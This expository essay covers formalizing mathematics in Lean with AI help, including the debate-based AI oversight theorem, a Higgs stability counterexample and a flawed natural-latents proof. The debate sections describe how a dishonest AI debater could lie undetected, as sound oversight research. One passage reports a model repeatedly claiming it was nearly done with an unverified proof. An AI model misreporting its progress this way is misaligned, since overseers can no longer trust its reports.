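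By then Claude had worked for half a day and written nearly 2,000 lines of Lean. Four theorems matched the paper, one needed a slight change, two still had extra assumptions and one had no proof. The whole job took nearly two working days, more than 5,000 lines and over a third of the student's weekly usage limit. In the later hours, the student's role was "to basically say please keep working", and they found the experience surprisingly exhausting.

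The student concluded that this goes smoothly only if the original proofs are correct and spell out their lemmas, and that the user must be expert enough to judge the definitions and statements. They also compared it to giving a problem to an automatic solver and waiting for a proof, a counterexample or a report that it found neither.

The student learned about rounding to odd, probably more than they would have from rereading the paper, by comparing Claude's theorems with their own and asking whether each extra assumption was necessary. Someone who didn't already know what the theorems should say might have accepted Claude's weaker versions. There is little sign that the student learned to write proofs in Lean, and Claude was not a good model for that. It would write a whole proof with errors and then repair it from the middle, while the student usually started from the statement and filled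 in one `sorry` at a time.

### LeanTutor: Lean behind a tutor that speaks English

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried using AI to translate proofs into Lean while leaving the proving to the learner. In their system, *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), students write proofs in ordinary language and never see any Lean. An AI model translates one step at a time into a tactic, and Lean checks it. If Lean reports only that some goals are still open, the program moves on to the next step. It treats any other error as the student's mistake.

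The exercises come from the Natural Number Game. In one flawed proof of a + b = b + a, the student reaches succ (a + d) = succ (d + a) and declares the two sides equal without using the induction hypothesis to swap a and d. Lean rejects this step. LeanTutor then looks for a way forward from the last correct step. The AI model suggests 12 tactics, Lean discards those that fail, and the program searches up to eight steps ahead for a complete proof. The proof cannot use the theorem being proved or any later one in the game. The student gets a description of the mistake, a hint and, separately, the next step.

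Patel and colleagues wrote 371 proofs to develop and test the system, including 146 incorrect ones that they made by deleting a step. Translation was difficult, even when they gave the model a correct reference proof of the same theorem in English and in Lean:

| Share translated correctly | No reference proof | With a reference proof |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps of correct proofs | 32.9% | 56.8% |
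| Whole correct proofs | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Incorrect proofs, up to the mistake | 14.4% | 30.1% |

The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would surely do better. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on the reference proof, and it correctly translated only 32% of the student steps that did not appear there. This matters for alignment theory, where a trainee's theorem often has no reference proof.

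Two graduate students with teaching experience rated the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs without knowing which system had written it. On a scale from 1 to 5, LeanTutor's hints scored 3.7 for accuracy, against 3.1 for the same model without Lean. Its suggested next steps scored 3.7 against 2.8, but both systems scored 3.4 for identifying the mistake. LeanTutor had translated all 21 proofs correctly, so these scores don't reflect its performance when translation fails. In those cases, it may tell a student that a correct step is wrong, though Patel and colleagues report that spot checks did not show this to be a big problem.

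By 2026 the team had a newer version. In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues tested it on 100 proofs from real homework in a linear algebra course. It turns each claim in a student's proof into a small lemma, which an AI prover tries to prove in Lean. According to the language model that compared the lemmas with the students' proofs, about 72% of the students' steps had a matching lemma, and 79% of the lemmas matched something a student had written.

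If a student jumps from the first line of a proof to the last, a strong AI prover may fill in everything between, and Lean will accept the result. Mehta and colleagues therefore withhold credit when the Lean proof of a single claim covers two or more items on the grading rubric. On 50 solutions to one problem, this raised agreement with human graders only from 57.1% to 62.1%, so the system still disagrees with them more than a third of the time. As provers get better, it will become harder to tell from a finished Lean proof how much of the argument the student worked out.

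Neither study measured whether students learned anything from the feedback.

### What courses allow, and how they examine

Courses on proof assistants now have to decide how much AI to permit. Four from 2026 chose quite differently:

| Course | AI use | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EPFL, Lausanne (Rocq) | Allowed for ideas and clarification, but students may not submit AI-written code or give assignments to a model | Labs, closed-book quizzes, a supervised lab, an oral explanation and a project |
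| CISPA, Saarbrücken (Lean) | Forbidden for writing Lean and solving assignments, allowed as a search engine | Assignments partly in Lean and partly by hand, then a project and an oral exam about it |
| UC Berkeley (Lean) | Allowed for general questions but not for homework solutions, unrestricted in the final project | Homework, participation and the project |
| Fields Institute, Toronto (Lean) | Part of the syllabus | Attendance and a project |

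CISPA (2026), a German research center, has the strictest rule, telling students that they can learn formalization "only by doing it". UC Berkeley's *Proving TCS and Math Theorems in Lean* (2026) first requires students to solve homework themselves, then lets them use any AI tool on a research project worth 60% of the grade. In the second half of the Fields Institute's *Elements of Mathematical Formalization and Auto-Formalization with Lean* (2026), students learn to build AI workflows that formalize mathematics. The course had 30 places and a waiting list of more than 50.

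The most detailed attempt to examine understanding is in EPFL's *CS-428* (2026). A program grades the take-home labs, and students may resubmit as often as they like. One lab begins in class without AI coding assistants, and its score combines the work finished in that session with the work finished at home. Each student also presents one theorem of their choice in an oral "checkoff" of eight to ten minutes. They spend three minutes explaining the idea of its proof without looking at the code or mentioning tactics, as if to a computer scientist who has never used Rocq, and then four minutes showing how the code follows that plan.

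A student who had only pasted in a proof would find those three minutes very uncomfortable. But explaining the proof is worth only 1.6% of the course grade, because the checkoff is 10% of the lab grade, the lab grade is 40% of the course grade, and fewer than half of the checkoff's points are for the explanation. The supervised lab and quizzes count for more, but they test whether a student can work without help more than whether they can explain a proof.

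A mentor could give the trainee's explanation much more weight in a weekly meeting. After the trainee describes the proof in plain English, the mentor could choose one assumption and ask which step would fail without it, and why. They can then delete the assumption and see which line Lean marks as an error.

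## Two researchers who formalized published results: AI debate and Higgs stability

In November 2023, Geoffrey Irving, then at Google DeepMind and now at an organization called Resolution, published a Lean proof of an alignment theory theorem from a paper he had just written with two colleagues. In 2026, Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath reported that he had tried to formalize a widely cited result about the Higgs field and found it was false. Both researchers had to write their own formal statements, as a trainee theorist with a new idea would, whereas students in a course usually get them from their teacher.

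### A debate with one question for the judge

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with the example of an AI system that drafts long legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. People have to judge the drafts to train the system, but having experts read all of them would cost far too much. In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed that two AI systems should argue over an answer in front of a human judge. Their analysis gave both systems unlimited computing power, so it left open whether an honest debater with realistic resources could beat a liar. The 2023 paper set out to show that it could.

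The 2023 paper represents human judgment as a random oracle, a box that answers yes or no to any question. Each question has its own probability of a yes, and the box draws a fresh answer every time. If three-quarters of people would say that a certain study has a serious flaw, the oracle says so with probability 3/4. The task is a plan with T steps, some of which put a question to the oracle, and the final step gives a yes or no. In Irving's Lean version, the debaters are Alice and Bob and the judge is Vera. At each step:

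1. Alice states the probability that the result of this step is yes.
2. Bob accepts her number or rejects it.
3. If he accepts, a random draw with that probability sets the result, and the debate moves to the next step.
4. If he rejects it, Vera puts this one question to the oracle many times. She decides for Alice if the share of yes answers is close to Alice's number, and for Bob otherwise. The debate ends there.

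If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study as flawed and claims that 3/4 of people would agree. Bob objects, and Vera asks human raters about that study alone, without having to look at the rest of the review.

The theorem requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most some small amount changes the probability of a final yes by less than K times that amount. K is large for a plan that needs a yes at each of 1,000 steps. If each yes has probability 0.999, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time, but at 0.998 it succeeds only about 14% of the time, so K must be above 230.

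For a K-Lipschitz plan that gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time, the theorem guarantees the following, where O(...) means "up to a constant factor":

- If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces Vera with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is no, an honest Bob gets Vera to reject the claim with probability at least 3/5, whatever Alice does.
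- An honest debater consults the oracle O(K²T log T) times, and Vera consults it O(K²) times.

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises the 3/5 chance of a correct verdict as close to 1 as needed. Vera's workload does not depend on T, so if K stays fixed, checking a plan with a million steps takes her no more work than checking one with a thousand. But the debate saves her work only if K is small compared with the square root of T. In the example with 1,000 yeses, K² is over 50,000, and Vera would do less work by carrying out the whole plan herself.

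The proof deals separately with big lies and small ones. If Alice's number is far off, Bob will almost certainly notice by sampling the oracle himself, and Vera will almost certainly agree with him. Small lies can go undetected at every step, but their combined effect is the same as running the plan with slightly different raters, and the Lipschitz condition limits how much that can change the result. When the right answer is no, the plan may wrongly output yes up to 1/3 of the time. Small lies add at most 1/150 and unlucky samples add 3/50, which brings the total to exactly 2/5.

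Because of these margins, Vera asks the disputed question about 20 million times with the paper's constants and K = 1. Irving's constants are different, but the theorem is about how the number of questions grows, and nobody should use it to budget for human raters.

### What Irving had to decide

In his announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the result "a fairly simple theorem" and says that formalizing it was fun. He was not a beginner, since the exercise taught him how Lean 4 differs from Lean 3. The work also gave him basic definitions for formalizing later results. The paper likewise describes learning Lean 4 as the main purpose of the formalization. It also says that readers unsure about a constant should trust the formalized one, which is sensible because the proof has many expressions like 192d² log 100.

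Irving's definitions took some thought. A randomized procedure in his code can only return a result, draw a random value, or ask an oracle a question and continue according to the answer. It has no other access to the oracle. If Vera's procedure could look up the oracle's probabilities, she would need no questions, and a bound on her questions would be meaningless. Irving also gave each player a separately labeled oracle, although all the oracles stand for the same human judgment, so that he could count each player's questions.

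Irving wrote his own probability type, which allows only finitely many possible outcomes. Mathlib has a more general one, but using it would have meant repeatedly proving that certain averages exist. He was "not perfectly confident" that writing his own was the right choice. In the paper's protocol, Alice and Bob produce each random draw together by adding two random real numbers between 0 and 1, which have infinitely many possible values. Irving's version uses an outside coin with two outcomes.

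The project's description, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists other differences between the Lean theorem and the paper's. The Lean theorem counts only oracle queries as time and does not cover memory. Its Lipschitz condition holds fixed something that the paper lets vary, so the theorem assumes less and is slightly stronger. These choices are reasonable, and a reader can find them without opening the code.

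The paper and the code also differ in a way that may matter more. Suppose a plan asks the same question a million times and compares the first half of the answers with the second half. Alice could bias the comparison by slightly overstating the probability in the first half and understating it in the second, each time by too little for Bob to object. The paper's Lipschitz condition does not seem to rule this out, because it covers only oracles that treat a repeated question the same way every time. In Irving's code, the players receive the full record of earlier results at each step. If the oracle's questions include that record, no question repeats exactly, and this problem disappears. Lean checked only the version in Irving's code, so a trainee who wanted to build on the theorem should probably start from that one.

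Outside readers also helped. Eric Wieser reviewed the code, and Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" in the announcement were "marks out of 5". Irving explained that they were probabilities of success and admitted that his theorem statement was "pretty lazy". The paper gives the soundness as 2/5 because it counts how often Vera accepts a false claim instead of how often she rejects one. The two versions agree, but someone who knew only one convention could easily think one of them was wrong.

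Lean could not check whether people behave like the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and ask whether their results would still hold if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. They also assume that Alice can write out her reasoning in steps that careful people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that natural attempts to go further, using debates that keep splitting a question into smaller ones, run into the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can easily produce an argument with a flaw that the honest one cannot find in a reasonable time. The same three researchers, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, responded with a new protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). *How to Avoid Debate*, out by July 2026, studies protocols that need only one prover. A formal proof of the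 2023 theorem is a sound base for this work, but it does not make the assumptions any more realistic.

### A theorem with a part left out on purpose

Irving's next example is smaller and a better model for a trainee. It concerns predictions about events that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient's tumor will spread. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) judge such predictions by whether outcomes simulated from them can be told apart from real ones. The simulation keeps the real patients but replaces each outcome with a random draw from the predicted probabilities. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every test in a chosen family accepts the real and simulated patient-outcome pairs at rates that differ by at most ε.

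A learning algorithm can reach this by repeatedly using a test that distinguishes the simulated outcomes from the real ones to adjust the predictions, until no test succeeds. In May 2025, *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) announced a Lean proof that a procedure of this kind yields a small circuit, a fixed network of simple operations that computes the predictions. With |Y| possible outcomes, the circuit's size is O(|Y| log |Y| / ε²), regardless of the number of patients or tests. For ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300 before the constant factor.

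In a two-sentence caveat directly below the theorem, Irving noted that Dwork and colleagues also work out how much data and time the learning takes. He explained that he had not formalized that part because his own work in AI safety needed only the existence of a small circuit. So a hospital with 10,000 patient records could not use the Lean theorem to find out whether that was enough data. A note like this shows a reviewer where the formal theorem differs from the published one, but a trainee should still test the formal statement itself.

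Irving had first tried to define a more general kind of circuit, in which parts with different types of input and output could plug together. Lean rejected recursive functions on it, and he then realized he didn't need the generality. On paper he could have written "circuit" without choosing between the definitions.

### A standard result about two Higgs fields

The Higgs field gives other particles their mass. In the Standard Model of particle physics, its value at each point is a pair of complex numbers called a doublet. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second doublet. Its potential is a formula with 14 adjustable real numbers that assigns an energy to every combination of field values. If that energy can fall without limit, physicists call the potential unstable and generally reject the model.

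*Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) gave a general test for stability and became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith wanted to add it to Physlib, a community-run library of physics in Lean. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), he recalls that he meant this as a "tick-box exercise". He chose the paper because it was already quite mathematical and seemed unlikely to contain a mistake.

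His formal definition of a stable potential is short:

```
∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

Stability means that there is a real number c such that, for all field values H, the potential is at least c. Because c comes before "for all" in the definition, the same lower bound on the energy has to hold for every combination of field values.

The 2006 paper simplifies the problem by describing the fields with a number K₀, their overall size, and an arrow k of length at most 1, which can loosely be called their direction. The potential then becomes

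V = K₀ · J₂(k) + K₀² · J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. Tooby-Smith formalized this much without trouble. The paper went on to claim that a potential is stable exactly when every direction passes a test, which he calls condition C: either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

For large fields, K₀² is much bigger than K₀, so a positive J₄ term eventually outweighs the J₂ term, however negative J₂ is. If J₄ is zero, only J₂ matters. Every direction that passes the test therefore has a floor, which makes the claim plausible, but the floors may get lower and lower from one direction to the next, so there may be no single floor for all of them.

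### The potential that breaks the test

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that every stable potential satisfies condition C. The converse is false. In his counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two coordinates of the arrow. J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since the arrow has length at most 1, k₂ is then zero, and so is J₂. Condition C therefore holds in every direction.

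In their corrected paper, Maniatis and colleagues give a formula for the lowest energy in a direction where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, which is −J₂² / (4J₄). Applying it to arrows of length 1 that get closer and closer to k₁ = 1 gives these values:

| k₁ | k₂ (rounded) | Lowest energy in that direction | Field size K₀ where it occurs (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −1 | 2.5 |
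| 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.98 | −0.199 | −24.75 | 249 |
| 0.9998 | −0.02 | −2,499.75 | 250,000 |

The energy has a lower bound along each direction, but that bound falls without limit as k₁ approaches 1. At k₁ = 1 the energy is exactly zero, so someone who checked only that direction would see nothing wrong. In terms of the original fields, the potential is 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴, and Tooby-Smith expects that many readers would take it for stable. For any proposed lower bound c, his Lean proof gives specific field values with energy below c. This proves that the potential is unstable, which getting stuck in Lean could not have done.

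Tooby-Smith also proved a correct test. A potential is stable if and only if J₄ is never negative and there is one number c such that J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. By the formula for the lowest energy, this means the potential never goes below −c in any direction. This test is harder to use than condition C because c has to work for all directions at once. He believes it is still an open question whether anyone can find a simpler test.

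Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith in a footnote. Their main theorem, which restates condition C in a form convenient for calculation, now leaves the borderline case to a separate test like the one above. Tooby-Smith had not formalized that restatement, so Lean confirmed only that condition C fails. The conclusion that the main theorem also failed came from reading the paper, and the correction leaves little reason to doubt it.

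The error probably has little effect on other physics. It applies only to potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists test stability using just the J₄ part, where the 2006 paper was right. Tooby-Smith doesn't think the error has a major effect on the paper's other results, such as those on particle masses.

### What a learner could expect

Neither researcher reports how long the work took, and neither was a typical learner. Irving already knew the previous version of Lean and was formalizing his own theorem. Tooby-Smith had started a Lean library for high-energy physics, and *HepLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) already includes some Higgs physics. A newcomer who got stuck on condition C might well have spent weeks blaming their own Lean skills.

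Irving had to decide what information a procedure may use and what counts as a cost, which the debate paper mostly describes in prose. The paper Tooby-Smith formalized already gave explicit formulas for the field values and potential, so most of his definitions copy it closely. His important step was to define "stable" with the quantifier on c first and to keep it first. A trainee who has never used Lean could take the same care with a theorem from their own draft, by writing out every "for all" and "there exists" in order and checking that no step swaps two of them without comment.

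The rest of the work now takes much less effort because of AI systems. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, offer a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper of less than 150 pages that relies only on its own contents and Mathlib. They needed special workflows for this in early 2026, but by November these were largely unnecessary. Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively, and argues that his results carry an extra guarantee because a person wrote and checked every statement. "Guarantee" is too strong, since people also write wrong definitions. But a trainee who asks an AI system for the whole formalization will miss the decisions that taught Irving and Tooby-Smith something. Trainees could instead write the definitions first and leave only the proofs to the system.

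### Why physics is a useful comparison

Theoretical physicists usually accept looser proofs than mathematicians do. They often trust an argument because it works in the cases they care about and fits with other results. Alignment theorists write in much the same way, mixing exact formulas with appeals to intuition. Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had noticed the error in twenty years, although the paper was widely cited. A trainee should therefore not assume that an alignment result is correct just because many people have used it.

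Physicists could tolerate this error because it concerned a borderline case that few of them needed. Alignment theorists often can't ignore such cases, because their theorems have to hold against an opponent who looks for the worst one. In the debate, a dishonest Alice would choose the direction where the floor sinks. The same mistake is easy to make about AI oversight. "For every AI system, some amount of oversight keeps it safe" does not imply that a single amount of oversight keeps every AI system safe.

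Tooby-Smith draws the "worrying extrapolation" that many physics papers contain errors like this, since this paper was one of the first that anyone had tried to formalize. One paper isn't enough to estimate how common such errors are, but there is now more evidence, at least for textbooks. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes an AI system that formalized 505 of 509 items in a standard textbook on quantum computing and corrected 24 errors. That is about one error for every 21 items in a book that students and teachers have read closely for years, although some of the errors may be trivial.

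Alignment theorists could also follow Physlib's example and begin before they agree on what an agent is. Physlib's contributors choose a starting point, as a physicist does in a paper, derive what follows and connect it to something more fundamental later, rather than trying to derive all of physics from axioms. By November 2026 the library had 120 contributors. Tooby-Smith explains in his slides from that month, *Physlib* (2026), that human reviewers check whether each addition makes sense as physics as well as whether it is good mathematics. An alignment library would also need reviewers who can recognize when a definition of "agent" that Lean accepts is the wrong one.

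## A theorem about natural latents: a wrong proof in 2025, a Lean proof in 2026

In August 2025, the alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell announced a proof of a conjecture that had held up their work for months. The proof was readable, but two readers found a fatal flaw in it that October. In August 2026, Lorell published a different proof, which he had made with AI models and which Lean accepts. This proof is almost certainly right, but Lorell has not read it closely.

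### Temperature, a foggy mirror and goose pimples

A latent is a hidden variable that someone adds to a model to explain what they observe. Suppose that on cold mornings a mirror fogs up and the person in front of it gets goose pimples. The temperature explains why these go together. Someone who already knows the temperature can't predict the goose pimples any better by looking at the mirror.

A latent variable is natural if it explains the dependence between two observables and either observable alone is enough to recover it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for such variables because two minds can make the same predictions using quite different concepts. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the same dependence. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, Alice then knows that her concept can be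 translated into Bob's terms.

Real examples are only approximately natural, so the theory needs a measure of error. Two quantities from information theory provide it. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. I(A; B | C) is the amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. For observables X and Y and a latent Λ, the errors are:

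- mediation, or how much dependence Λ leaves unexplained: I(X; Y | Λ)
- redundancy, or what the other observable would add about Λ: I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y)

A latent is an approximate stochastic natural latent if all three are small. A deterministic one has a stricter redundancy condition, which requires H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) to be small, so that each observable nearly determines Λ.

In the mirror example, temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. A foggy mirror shows that the morning is cold, and goose pimples add almost nothing to that, but neither shows whether it is three degrees or four. "Cold enough to fog the mirror" is a deterministic latent, provided that skin and mirror react at about the same temperature. The extra detail can also be pure noise. Appending a coin toss to a natural latent leaves the stochastic errors unchanged but raises H(Λ | X) by one bit.

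### One constant for every distribution

Wentworth and Lorell preferred deterministic latents, which are simpler to work with, but feared that they were less general. In April 2025, they offered a prize in *$500 Bounty Problem* for a proof that nothing is lost. In the form that Lorell later proved, the theorem states that there is a number C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values and any joint distribution, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

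I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C · [ I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y) ]

for every latent Λ. In other words, if a good stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is at most C times worse.

As in Tooby-Smith's definition of a stable potential, the constant is chosen first, so one C has to work for every distribution. If C could depend on the distribution, the claim would be nearly trivial. A latent that always takes the same value has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X; Y), so some deterministic latent always exists if a large enough error is acceptable.

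The theorem is easy to prove when the stochastic errors are exactly zero. The possible pairs of values of X and Y fall into separate blocks, X and Y are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic latent. With small errors, the blocks may no longer be cleanly separated, and it is no longer obvious how to divide the pairs into blocks.

Wentworth and Lorell's bounty excluded approximations that hold only for small errors "unless they provably apply globally", a condition that looks prescient now.

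### How the 2025 proof shrank the problem

Nobody had claimed the prize by August, when Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), with an error bound of 9 times the original. They first replaced Λ with a resampled copy, Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given Y. Since the draw doesn't use X, one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero. They then improved Λ′ as far as possible and merged some of its values, which turned it into a deterministic latent.

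All this depends on the resampling adding little redundancy error. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), they had given a separate proof that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε.

The errors are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how badly a distribution Q predicts data that really come from P. The formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), and it is awkward because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two short steps can add up to a very long one. The proof gets around this by shrinking the errors and then switching to an easier measure:

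1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability s and is otherwise blank. Every error shrinks by the factor s, so if the theorem fails anywhere, it also fails for arbitrarily small errors.
2. For small errors, replace D(P‖Q) with 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², twice the squared Hellinger distance. This is ordinary Euclidean distance between lists of square roots.
3. Get from the start to the end in three hops, each of length at most √ε. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

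One early reader wrote that they were suspicious of the shrinking trick because it "feels like magic", though everything else made sense. The trick is correct by itself, but the error comes from combining it with the approximation that follows.

### The term that does not go away

The calculation is short. For one outcome, let t = (√Q − √P)/√P, the relative change in the square root. Then P ln(P/Q) = −2P ln(1 + t). Expanding the logarithm and using the fact that P and Q each sum to 1 gives

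D(P‖Q) = 2 Σ P t² − ⅔ Σ P t³ + …

The leading term is exactly the Hellinger expression. The other terms can safely be dropped if t is small, that is, if Q/P is close to 1. But the shrinking step multiplies P and Q by the same s, which cancels in t, so t does not change. If Q was a quarter of P before the shrinking, it is still a quarter of P afterwards.

When readers pointed this out, Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the third-order term still goes to zero because it contains a factor of P. That's true, but the leading term goes to zero at the same rate. For a single outcome, the third-order term is t/3 times the size of the leading term, however small s is. They soon agreed that the approximation needs Q/P ≈ 1 and that their construction does not provide it.

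The gap can be very large, because twice the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 4, while D(P‖Q) has no upper limit. D(P‖Q) is large when an outcome has a moderate probability under P but a probability close to zero under Q.

Resampling can produce this situation. Suppose two sensors, X and Y, are on a lamp that is on half the time. They agree except that, once in a million readings, X reads "off" and Y reads "on". Λ is 1 if X reads "on" and a fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Λ depends only on X and the coin, so I(Λ; Y | X) is zero. The other redundancy error comes from the rare disagreements. In those cases, someone who sees only Y gives Λ = 1 a chance of about a half when Λ is certainly 0, which is a mild mistake.

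If Λ′ is resampled from Y instead, it is 1 about half the time when X and Y disagree. But someone who sees only that X is "off" gives that a chance of one in a million. This is a much larger error, and it grows as disagreements become rarer.

| Chance of a disagreement | Redundancy error of Λ | Redundancy error of Λ′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
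| 1 in a trillion | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.7 |

The ratio passes 9 at about one in a million and keeps growing, so the resampling theorem fails whatever constant it uses. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but replacing the zeros here with tiny positive numbers barely changes the table.) The example doesn't refute the main conjecture, because Λ is not a good natural latent. The sensors still almost always agree when Λ is 0, so its mediation error is large.

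### A counterexample that looked like a bug

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw during a project at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. They had planned to attempt the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project began, so they decided to understand every step of the proof and then improve the 9 (Gillen and Harwood, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

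They worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. Before trying to improve the constant, they looked for numerical evidence that a better one was possible, and their program returned a distribution that contradicted the theorem. One of them was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for the bug in the code before they went back to the proof. They took about 20 hours to read it and find the flaw, then several more days to verify what they had found.

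The suspicion was reasonable because nearly all the probability in these examples sits on one outcome, and ordinary computer arithmetic loses precision when subtracting almost equal numbers. They switched to SymPy, a program for exact and high-precision calculation, but it turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost precision too. Their counterexample was still real, with a ratio above 10, and with Lorell's help they later found others in which the ratio goes to infinity.

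Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own tests and had also attributed them to numerical error. The plot they published with the proof seemed reassuring because its worst case implied a constant of about 8, just under the 9 in their theorem. But a search among ordinary-looking probabilities can easily miss this kind of failure. In the lamp example, a disagreement rate of one in a thousand implies a constant of only 4.7.

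Four people had a wrong theorem and numbers that contradicted it, and at first they all believed the theorem. Gillen and Harwood did better than most readers would have because they wanted an explanation for the numbers. A less patient trainee would probably have mistaken the result for a bug and excluded very small probabilities from the search.

### Where Lean would have stopped

Lean has no rule for replacing one quantity with another that is approximately equal. To type the Hellinger step, Wentworth and Lorell would have had to state how close the two quantities are and under what conditions, and then prove it. After some routine work, they would probably have reached a goal of roughly this shape:

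```
P Q d : ℝ
hP : 0 < P
hd : |√Q - √P| < d
⊢ |√Q - √P| < d * √P
```

A small Hellinger distance gives the assumption `hd`. The expansion needs the goal, that the change is small compared with √P, and this does not follow from `hd`. If P = 0.0001, Q = 0.0004 and d = 0.02, the square roots differ by 0.01, which is less than d but far more than d√P = 0.0002.

The published argument addresses this gap by saying that the divergence is smooth, so a second-order approximation is valid close to P. For any fixed P, the approximation is good in some neighborhood. But the shrinking step also changes P, and the neighborhood shrinks with it. The physicists' test for a stable Higgs potential failed in much the same way, because there was a bound in each direction but no single bound for all directions.

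Someone stuck on that goal might well have blamed a missing lemma in Mathlib, typed `sorry` and carried on, but the file would still have shown that the rest of the proof depended on this one unproved inequality. Testing one inequality with a few numbers takes minutes, whereas Gillen and Harwood had to consider the whole argument.

### From October to the following August

Wentworth and Lorell posted their reactions below the bug report as they worked. By their third update, they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They tried a more general conjecture about chaining such conditions, but Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples. At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the resampling theorem for a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays bounded and obeys a form of the triangle inequality. The theorem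 did not cover the measure of error they used in the rest of their work.

The theorems in the September paper on translating concepts between agents still hold, because they do not use resampling. The paper defines natural latents by the deterministic condition, a rewrite Wentworth and Lorell had planned because they thought they had shown that it lost nothing. The error removed the reason to think that the theorems also covered the stochastic cases.

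Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the conjecture part time. By January 2026 they had a nearly complete proof that, when X and Y each have two equally likely values, the best deterministic latent is at most about 1.82 times worse than the best stochastic one. Tens of hours of automated searching, which included variables with three values, found no worse ratio. They had no good leads on a general proof, and wrote that perhaps an automated theorem prover would crack it "in the next year or two", which happened seven months later.

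Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using AI models to formalize and prove the theorem in Lean 4. The resulting proof gives C = 1771. He did not publish it in prose, joking that it was unfit to present, and he did not try to explain where the number comes from.

Another researcher had tried nearly the same thing and failed. They prompted Claude Fable in the background for about two weeks, until it reported a similar result with a large constant. They didn't trust the result and asked for a Lean proof. They gave up after another week, during which the model kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. By then it had found and repaired dozens of flaws, and they could not tell how much of the argument was valid, which a finished Lean proof would have settled.

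### What the constant is worth

Other people soon joined in, most of them using AI models of their own, to lower the constant or show how low it could go.

| Bound on the smallest possible C | Where it comes from | Checked in Lean? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 9 | Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof | No, and the proof is invalid |
| At most 1771 | Lorell's 2026 proof | Yes |
| At most 698 | A contributor using Claude Fable | Yes |
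| At most 96 | A later contribution to Lorell's project | Submitted as Lean code |
| At least about 1.82 | Gillen and Harwood's calculations | No |
| At least about 1.838 | Lorell's numerical tests | No |
| At least 1.948 | Another contributor | Unclear, though they had offered to prove 1.9 in Lean |

A lower bound is much easier to find than an upper bound, because one distribution is enough to prove it, while an upper bound has to hold for every distribution on any finite number of values. If X and Y have two values each, there are only 15 essentially different functions Γ to try. The old value of 9 lies between the best lower and upper bounds, so it may still be correct.

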